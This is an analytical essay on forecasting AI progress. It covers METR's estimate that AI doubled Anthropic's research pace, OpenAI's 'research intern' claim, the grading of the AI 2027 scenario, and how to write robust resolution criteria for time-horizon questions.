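The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that overfitting to benchmarks could also have inflated the estimate.

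METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that AI had made it worth testing ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research, since Epoch AI had found an acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

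If 80% means four fifths of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's speed to 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic's progress would then have doubled, but not entirely because of AI. Press reports blurred this distinction and others. Newsroom America described the study as claiming that AI might be accelerating progress by a factor of two. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks and moving the baseline to November 2025, when by METR's account the acceleration had already begun.

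Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the details could help other developers speed up, which is plausible. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached any conclusion. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

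METR can vouch for the estimate of "about twice", but nobody else can recalculate it. It is still far better than a figure from Anthropic alone, but it would make a poor forecasting target unless METR agreed in advance to repeat the exercise with the same baseline and access.

### OpenAI's research intern

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the company expected to have AI that could do research "on the level of a research intern" by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. Chief executive Sam Altman added that the intern-level system would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that OpenAI might totally fail at the goal.

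On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It now defined a research intern as a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The original wording compares AI with a person, while the new wording describes a type of task. The new version is harder in one respect, because a few days' work for a skilled researcher could take an intern weeks. But it covers only well-defined tasks and sets no required success rate. Interns also learn during a summer and sometimes come up with their own ideas, neither of which the new version requires.

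OpenAI's data could support either answer. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours had needed at least one human intervention. Even in October, agents completed only about a third of tasks that long without help. A resolver who wanted an AI that usually finishes a few days' work unaided would have said no, but one who thought of interns as needing a lot of supervision could reasonably have said yes.

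Before the announcement, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that GPT-5.6 was preferable to a human intern for most tasks. This is a third standard, and arguably the closest to what "on the level of a research intern" suggests.

OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, ran the classifier used to judge success and announced the result in the month the goal was due. Outsiders can dispute the definition, but they would need records of the delegated tasks to dispute the result. The goal for March 2028 has the same weakness. Altman called it a "true automated AI researcher" in 2025, but OpenAI's September post describes a system that works under human supervision.

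### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The 2024 version set it at two years of average progress in one year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic estimated that this compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year. Either an observed or a projected increase of that size could meet it.

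In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

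METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

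This was not a reinterpretation, since the policy had allowed for projections from the start, but allowing them leaves the milestone with several possible dates. A question about when Anthropic declared the milestone would resolve to November 2026. A question about when the models crossed the threshold might resolve to July or earlier if METR's suspicion is right. A question that required Anthropic to observe the speed-up would still be open. Allowing projections makes sense for a safety measure, which should take effect before the danger arrives, but a forecaster would want separate questions for observed and expected progress.

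METR could challenge Anthropic's August statement only because Anthropic had shown METR the private report. Investors and regulators have some leverage over the November statement, since a company can face legal action over false statements in a securities filing. But a sincere expectation about future models is very hard to prove false.

### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Their 2019 partnership covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. The definition came from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access to future systems by deciding that OpenAI had met this vague definition.

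In December 2024 journalists reported that a later, undisclosed agreement defined AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. An accountant could check whether OpenAI had earned $100 billion, but judging whether a system is able to generate that much requires a forecast. The two definitions could also be met at very different times. AI might outperform people at most work while competition kept OpenAI's profits low, or OpenAI might earn $100 billion from systems that still couldn't do most jobs.

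When OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in October 2025, they took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration it made. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies announced neither the panel's members nor the test it would apply.

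In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the remaining terms that depended on AGI. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped and run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, and Microsoft's non-exclusive licence runs until 2032. The two companies, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, had tried relying on a board's judgment, a profit figure and an expert panel before they settled on calendar dates. Greg Brockman said of AGI that September that "we're there", but the payments didn't depend on whether he was right.

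## What happened when forecasters graded themselves

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with calendar dates in their contract, but forecasters can't, because the date is what they are trying to predict. They can instead predict what should happen before then and check those predictions as they go. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, gave figures for benchmark scores, time horizons, computing power, revenue and the speed-up of AI research, so grading it tests all of these metrics at once.

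In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The scenario dates a "superhuman coder" to March 2027, whereas Eli Lifland's median was 2030, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Reaching that milestone in mid-2030 would mean progress at 37% of the scenario's pace, so a grade well below 100% would not have surprised Lifland.

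### The pace of progress

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario's numerical predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means progress is on schedule and 0.5x means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took six months instead of the predicted two, a pace of about 0.33x.

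| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome or grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Two candidate curves | 0.66x or 1.04x |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Speed-up of AI research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |
| Largest training run | Growing | Unknown, probably behind |

Overall, the forecasters put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Taking the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

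The AI Futures Project prefers the category average because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a good reason not to let compute dominate, but it would have been more convincing if the group had published the weights in April 2025. The choice matters a good deal if the whole scenario runs at a constant fraction of its original speed:

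| Pace | Source of the figure | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline grade | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of averaging method alone changes the forecast date for superintelligence by 17 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they moved the headline dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

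### What counted as the prediction

The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified gave a number and a date, but graders could still use different scores for the same model. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's assessment, used 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 instead of 74.5%. It also cited 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and called the forecast remarkably close. The higher scores may come from runs in which the model made several attempts and picked the best.

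People also disagreed about the starting point. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 72%, while a commenter in a forum thread started by tdo put the best score at the time of publication at about 64%. The grade can be calculated as the share of the predicted rise that actually happened:

| Starting score | Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% | Opus 4.1 scored 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.19x | 0.62x |
| 64% | 0.50x | 0.76x |

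Epoch AI points out that people can expect advanced AI to arrive late either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they consider benchmarks a poor guide. So even if forecasters agreed that a benchmark forecast had missed, that should change the timelines of people who rely on benchmarks more than those of people who never trusted them.

In August 2025 another commenter in the same thread noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the forecasting model. Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained that the graphed curve contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical trajectory from the model behind the scenario, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

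Reporting both numbers was right. But most readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66x is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04x is more useful for judging the model. AI would take over coding in late 2027 at 0.66x and in December 2026 at 1.04x, so the error in the graph moves the date by almost a year.

The grade for research uplift was low mainly because the forecasters revised their estimate of past uplift. The AI Futures Project explained that it published the scenario before METR released the trial in which AI slowed developers down. It later lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

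Suppose the scenario had started with an uplift of 1.2 and predicted 1.4 by December, and the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. Uplift grew by exactly the predicted amount, but it made no progress measured from the scenario's starting value. The grade is 1x if the forecaster corrects the baseline and 0x if not. Both grades are useful, since the corrected one shows how fast uplift grew and the uncorrected one shows that its level was behind the scenario.

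Cotra had a similar problem when she graded her own forecast of AI companies' revenue in 2025. She had predicted growth from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. A friend then told her that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. With the same growth rate from that figure, she would have predicted $24 billion, so about half of her error may have come from the starting figure.

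Nobody outside the companies could settle the prediction about the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo stressed that they were very uncertain, but their best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before the scenario came out. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's next big model, trained with 10^27 FLOP, "increasingly plausible".

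The scenario's qualitative predictions mostly got good grades, but they left more room for interpretation. It predicted that AI coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo found little sign of heavy use there but judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. They also credited the scenario with predicting that companies would update models "frequently", but a reader who had taken this to mean retraining every day or week gave it a B or B-minus.

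### From 65% to "five months ahead"

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was about 75%, based on new data. The August update widened this to 70–90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged.

The August grading also used a different list of predictions. It dropped older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures, split research uplift into public and internal figures, and left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Removing SWE-bench Verified probably raised the grade, while removing compute predictions that were on schedule may have lowered it. Regrading February's list with August's data would show how much of the rise came from faster progress.

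The August update's biggest miss was on public attention to AI, which the forecasters had measured with a survey. The survey showed no progress, but the forecasters felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. A commenter objected that this impression came disproportionately from people who already cared about AI. One forecaster agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the chosen metric over the team's impressions. To its credit, the team had kept the bad result in the grade.

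The August grade of 75% meant that reality was about four months behind the scenario. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, found that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI had sped up AI progress. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they derived a speed-up of 1.7x due to AI alone, which is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

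The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3x to 3x into 1.2x to 2.4x, so "five months" is much less certain than it sounds. The result still surprised the group. Even Kokotajlo, who made its most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

Time horizons gave a very different impression. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated that a typical trajectory matching the scenario reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September. One more doubling by December would make that 80 hours, and the 80% horizon would be 16 to 20 hours if it remained a fifth to a quarter as long. That is nearly three doublings short of 120 hours, or nine to ten months behind the scenario. A trajectory that the group built by hand in its newer model has an 80% horizon of about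 a year by the same date, which would put actual progress about two years behind.

Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to the acceleration, which is closer to what they want to predict. Tadepalli argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who forecast late dates often expect the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything, to be slow because companies lack data from other fields. METR's report doesn't address that step. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

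### New milestones and thresholds

The forecasters also changed the milestone they were forecasting. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, and by November 2026 the main forecast was about a Superhuman AI Researcher.

- An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is a slightly easier target than the superhuman coder.
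- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two definitions cover everything that makes AI useful to its developers, including things that no benchmark measures. But they depend on a choice that no company is likely to face, so a resolver would have to guess what the company would do.

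| Forecast | Milestone | How the group estimated it | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | 80% horizon of 3 years | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | 80% horizon of 1 year | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Horizon, coding uplift and revenue | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Several extrapolations and METR's report | 2027 |

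In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon in response to Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

By simple extrapolation, three quarters of the shift came from faster measured progress and a quarter from lowering the threshold. From an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, reaching three working years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year removes another six months. The group's full model gives earlier dates because it allows horizon growth to speed up.

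By August the group doubted that any finite time horizon clearly corresponded to an Automated Coder, so it added revenue and coding uplift. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, D is the doubling time of the extra speed and U is the uplift of an Automated Coder, the wait is

t = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

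Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an arrival date of May 2028. Using 32 for the final uplift, as the full model does, adds only three and a half months. But today's uplift is much harder to estimate. The arrival date is May 2029 with the 1.2 from METR's second trial, and September 2027 with the 4 from Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026. The new method therefore has a clearer threshold than time horizons do, but a much less reliable measurement of AI's current level.

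### Updating or moving the target?

There is a good case that all of this is honest updating. The group published its old forecasts next to the new ones, explained the error in its graph and kept reporting results that made it look bad. Its dates also moved both earlier and later. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Correcting the early-2025 estimate of uplift lowered the group's grade, so self-interest doesn't explain that correction.

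The changes make the scenario a weaker test. Opus 4.6 moved the Automated Coder date twice, by raising the horizon trend and by leading Kokotajlo to lower the horizon he thought necessary. He had reason to lower it, because the model showed how useful an AI with a given horizon can be. But if every impressive model lowers the requirement, the original forecast about horizons never gets a clear result. A forecaster could avoid this by continuing to score the three-year threshold alongside the new one.

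In August the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI progress is as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had hardly considered them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The new condition makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to refute. If governments restrict training and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

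Readers can also confuse the group's milestones with one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people mean by AI "timelines", including the creation of a capable system, its effects on the physical world and the point when people can no longer change course. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. They use the same milestone and year, so they disagree about AI rather than wording.

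### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 and her 80th was about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 led with about five hours. Cotra explained in March that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours, and that she had chosen a higher median because recent progress might be faster.

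METR then changed its task suite twice. The answer to Cotra's question now depends on which suite counts:

| Task suite | Longest 50% horizon | Result for Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, in use when she made it | About 5 hours | Far too high |
| Version 1.1, from late January | Above 16 hours, with no reliable figure | Unclear |
| TH2, from November | About 40 hours | At her 80th percentile |

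The first row is absurd as a verdict on AI progress. METR used version 1.0 only for models released up to November 2025, so the record on that suite couldn't rise after that. Version 1.1 covered newer models but had too few hard tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

TH2 is the fairest choice, because Cotra had written in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that this would change the mix of tasks somewhat. Measured with TH2, the outcome was above her median but within the range she considered likely. METR could still report a longer horizon before 31 December. But the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates, and if they were 1.7 times too long, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be almost exactly 24 hours.

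Cotra had already revised her forecast by March, when Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and she guessed that horizons on similar tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 40 hours in September, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 100 hours in early 2027, about a month after her deadline. Cotra was working at METR by the time she revised her forecast, so her employer would also resolve it.

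She also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean much. People can't usefully split up an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month-long project, and they nearly always split up one that takes years. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might make progress on projects of any length. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested instead measuring how long a large team of people would need. METR's existing times come from people working alone, so scoring a forecast in team time would require new measurements.

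## Writing criteria that hold

Cotra's 24-hour forecast had a number and a deadline, but she didn't specify which of METR's task suites would count. A question like "When will AI have a one-month time horizon?" also leaves that open, along with many other details that its writer could settle in advance.

A criterion also needs to define its units. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours. The difference is 2.1 doublings, or nearly eight months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. The April 2027 date calculated earlier uses METR's definition.

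### Adding the safeguards

**Instrument version.** METR's version 1.1 could never measure a 167-hour horizon, because none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. TH2, the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, has much longer tasks, so the question becomes "When will METR report a 167-hour time horizon on TH2?" Naming TH2 keeps the meaning of the question fixed if METR replaces the suite. It also rules out horizons measured on companies' internal work, which Naam found to be far shorter.

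The version has to include the human times and the fitting method. Nguyen and Fithian got different horizons from METR's results by changing the fitted curve. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 60% cut would delay the date a threshold is reached by almost five months. METR should still be free to repair broken tasks, since uncorrected mistakes can make a threshold impossible to reach.

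**Success rate.** In the figures tdo quotes, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If TH2 horizons differ by the same factor, AI will reach 167 hours at 80% about nine months later than at 50%. The rewrite uses 50%, METR's headline figure. Someone who wants to know what employers could delegate should choose 80% and expect the later date.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model from options that include Claude Code and Codex. Requiring one of them would keep conditions constant but would soon handicap models built for newer scaffolds. The rewritten criteria let METR choose, as long as it does so before the scored runs. They also limit each run to $50 per hour of human time, so that no model can reach the threshold at a price no customer would pay. The limit is still generous, since six runs of one 167-hour task could cost $50,100.

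METR's David Rein called the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. Cotra gave an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Suppose the interval is proportionally as wide when AI approaches a time horizon of one month, or 167 hours. If the lower bound has to pass 167 hours, the central estimate must reach 378 hours, which takes four more months. If only the upper bound has to pass it, the central estimate needs to reach just 30 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed.

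The rewritten criterion requires a central estimate of 167 hours and an interval whose lower end is at least 80 hours. With an interval like Opus 4.6's, the lower-end requirement adds only about two weeks.

METR sometimes can't give a central estimate. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. A criterion should therefore accept a published minimum if it is high enough, because otherwise the strongest models would be the hardest to recognise.

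**Resolver.** The rewrite has Metaculus's staff decide whether METR's figure satisfies the question, because METR's own staff may have forecasts of their own, as Cotra does. Naming the resolver in advance prevents a change after the results are in.

**Date of judgment.** Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, and METR added the model's time horizon 11 weeks later, on 3 February 2026. The rewrite uses the date the developer announced the model, so that METR's workload doesn't affect the answer. But METR doesn't test every model, and if it skips the first one that would have qualified, the date will be too late.

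The criteria also have to specify which published figure Metaculus should use. METR issued a correction in March 2026, 11 days after adding Opus 4.6. Waiting 90 days to resolve the question would have caught that correction and still produced a final answer.

METR may abandon its time-horizon metric. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that the metric may at some point not be worth maintaining in its original form, and that many possible replacements wouldn't use human hours.

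Annulling the question if METR retires the test would distort forecasts. METR is most likely to retire a test because AI has outgrown it, so annulment would mostly remove cases in which the answer was yes. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching a one-month time horizon by some deadline. If METR retires the test in half of those cases and in none of the others, only 43% of the cases that still count end in yes (0.3 / 0.7). To score well, the forecaster would have to answer 43% while believing 60%. The rewritten question instead converts the threshold to the new test if possible, and otherwise a small panel decides the answer.

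### The final wording

> **When will an AI complete month-long tasks half the time on METR's TH2 tests?**
>
> The answer is the date a developer announced the first model that meets conditions 1 to 3.
>
> 1. METR reports a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for the model on TH2, with a 95% interval whose lower end is at least 80 hours. METR uses the tasks, human times and fitting code of 20 November 2026, but may repair or remove broken tasks. A figure that METR calls unreliable doesn't count, but a stated minimum of at least 167 hours does.
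> 2. METR chose the scaffold before the scored runs, and nobody helped the model during them.
> 3. No run cost more than $50, in 2026 dollars, per hour of the task's human time. This condition applies only if METR reports costs.
> 4. Metaculus staff decide, using the figures on METR's website 90 days after METR first published the result. Later corrections don't count.
> 5. If METR replaces TH2, Metaculus converts both thresholds to the new scale, provided METR has tested at least ten models on both suites. If it hasn't, or if METR stops testing, three researchers who don't work for METR or an AI developer decide by majority which model, if any, would have qualified, and publish their reasons. Metaculus names them when the question opens.
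> 6. If no model announced before 2030 has qualified by 1 July 2030, the answer is "2030 or later".
>
> For example, a model with an estimate of 190 hours and an interval from 90 to 500 meets the thresholds in condition 1, but one with an estimate of 250 hours and an interval from 60 to 1,200 doesn't, because the lower end of its interval is below 80.

Neither METR nor Metaculus has agreed to any of this, and a real question writer would have to ask them first.

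The original question had eight words and this one has more than 250, which many forecasters won't read. People often answer the title instead, as they did with the Metaculus questions on AGI. The new title includes the test, the task length and the success rate, which are among the choices that most affect the date, so someone who reads only the title will still forecast roughly the right event. The examples also help because people can check a case faster than they can work through a rule.

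### The AI Forecasting Dictionary

Writing criteria like these can take many hours, and most writers start from nothing. Besides their database of 76 questions, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced the AI Forecasting Dictionary and the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, two tools meant to spread that work over many questions. Both date from about 2019, and a small company called Parallel managed them.

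Each dictionary entry has a definition, examples and non-examples. For instance, a job is "automatable" if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee at up to 10,000 times the cost. By this definition, the job of elevator operator was automatable in 2019, but the job of ambulance driver wasn't. The entry also allows "6 months of training or less", but it is unclear whether the person or the machine gets the training.

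Forecasters need to cite a particular definition because definitions can set very different cost limits. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allowed AI to cost only five times as much as a person, which is 2,000 times stricter than the looser definition's limit. If AI prices fell 16-fold a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimated, AI that just met the looser limit would take about 2.7 years to meet the stricter one.

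Under Parallel's *Guidelines*, each release of the dictionary has a version number. A forecaster adds a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.3.0" to a prediction, and the definitions in that release apply even if Parallel later changes them. A caret (^) marks a term the forecaster uses in a different sense. Links should go to archived pages so a resolver can see what forecasters saw.

A forecaster can also write just "ai-dict", which means the latest stable release, and accept the risk that definitions will change. But in October 2025 the website still showed the launch version, 0.3.0, and described it as not yet stable, so the shorter tag referred to nothing. The dictionary never became a standard, but citing a version number is still an easy way to stop a definition from changing after the forecast.

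### Did expert panels reduce disputes?

The Resolution Council was a group of volunteer AI researchers who would vote on questions that written rules couldn't settle. Its founders gave the example of a forecast, made in 2000, that an AI would learn superhuman Othello from self-play by 2020. AI methods were very probably good enough by then, but nobody had bothered to build the program. A council could rule on whether somebody could have built it. This would also help with Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, which requires the AI to play an old video game.

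The council was meant to require little time and money. Parallel estimated in its recruitment form that each member would spend about three hours on a batch of questions, with a new batch roughly every quarter. A council of five would therefore need about 60 hours a year, plus overhead. Members would receive a symbolic payment and wouldn't have to justify their votes.

There is little sign that forecasters used the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Parallel promised a reply within a week on its form for submitting questions, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, but an alert on the page still contained the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum".

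After the council ended, Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of AI questions, many of which resolve to the best estimate of a "resolution council". These cover topics such as the largest training run and the share of working hours that people spend overseeing AI. The list's compilers described how a council might work, but anyone using the questions would have to find one. They also doubted that a council should settle questions such as how risky a particular training run is, since its members might know no more than the forecasters.

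Nobody seems to have measured whether panels reduce disputes, and it would be hard to do. In the Metaculus tournament mentioned earlier, 4% of questions were annulled. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 questions resolved by panels and another 1,100 resolved in the usual way. Far fewer AI questions than that need a panel.

A panel can guarantee an answer, but it brings back the judgment that written criteria were supposed to remove, and forecasters have to predict what its members will think. This is worse when the panel votes without giving reasons, because nobody can learn from one decision how it will treat the next case. The rewritten question limits the problem because the panel decides only when the measurements fail, and it must explain its decision.

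### A frozen test

For a forecast that runs for years, the question writer can arrange the measurement as well as the wording. For example, an independent organisation could write a secret test now and run it later. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files now to prove later that nobody had changed them.

If the organisation writes 50 month-long tasks and pays three professionals $100 an hour to attempt each one, measuring the human completion times alone would cost about $2.5 million. The organisation would also have to survive until the test date and keep old software running.

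A fixed test of whether AI has reached a one-month horizon needs tasks that take a person only about a month. If every model passes them all in 2029, the test will have shown that AI reached that horizon. Saturation, the usual objection to fixed tests, would ruin a test meant to track progress. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a test that could still measure the best AI at the end of 2029 would need tasks that take a person about 36 years.

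Companies may also optimise for the test. Keeping the tasks secret prevents companies from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop them from training on similar tasks. The tasks also become harder to keep secret each time somebody sends them to a company's servers. The organisation could split its 50 tasks into five batches of ten and use a new batch each year, but then chance alone would often move a 50% success rate by 16 percentage points, compared with 7 points if it used all 50 at once.

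Freezing a test's tasks settles which ones count, but it doesn't make them representative. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warned that nobody has defined very well the larger set of tasks its suite is meant to sample, so different reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends.

The tester also has to be free to publish. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, METR could still disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. These disclosures help protect readers, but they aren't enough to resolve a forecast, so the contract for a frozen test should guarantee publication of the score.

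### Measuring the same models twice

If a test has to change, the evaluator can run the same models on the old and new versions to work out how to convert a threshold from one to the other. Costa recommends choosing models from different families and across the range of old scores. Models with open weights are especially useful because anyone can keep a copy and rerun it years later.

Suppose a successor to TH2 matches it at 40 hours, but each doubling on TH2 corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new test, as happened between METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1. The 167-hour threshold then becomes about 224 hours. Given Costa's uncertainty about that ratio, it could be anywhere from 172 to 292 hours, a range equivalent to almost three months of progress.

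A more precise conversion would require testing many more models. Costa thought 31 systems were necessary to detect a 10% difference in pace, and at one to two weeks each, METR would need between seven months and more than a year to test them. Older models would also fail nearly all the new tasks, and the newest would pass nearly all the old ones, so testing either group would provide little information. The rewritten question requires at least ten models, as a compromise between precision and what METR could plausibly do.

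### Conditional questions

A frozen test and a good conversion both keep a proxy stable, but they don't connect it to transformative AI. Conditional questions can do some of that work:

- Will an AI reach a 167-hour horizon on TH2 by the end of 2028?
- If it does, will an AI meet Epoch AI's employee standard on every task in its November 2026 test within two years?
- If that happens too, will world output exceed its previous peak by 15% in any of the five years after that?

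The second question is worth asking because every model Hong tested fell short of that standard. METR also saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended research task, although the model solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved.

If a forecaster answers 80%, 50% and 10%, the chance of all three events is 4%. The overall chance of explosive growth also includes the routes on which an earlier event doesn't happen, so a complete tree for three yes-or-no events takes seven questions. Answering all seven is a lot of work for one forecast, but it would show whether two people disagree about AI's abilities or about the effects of those abilities.

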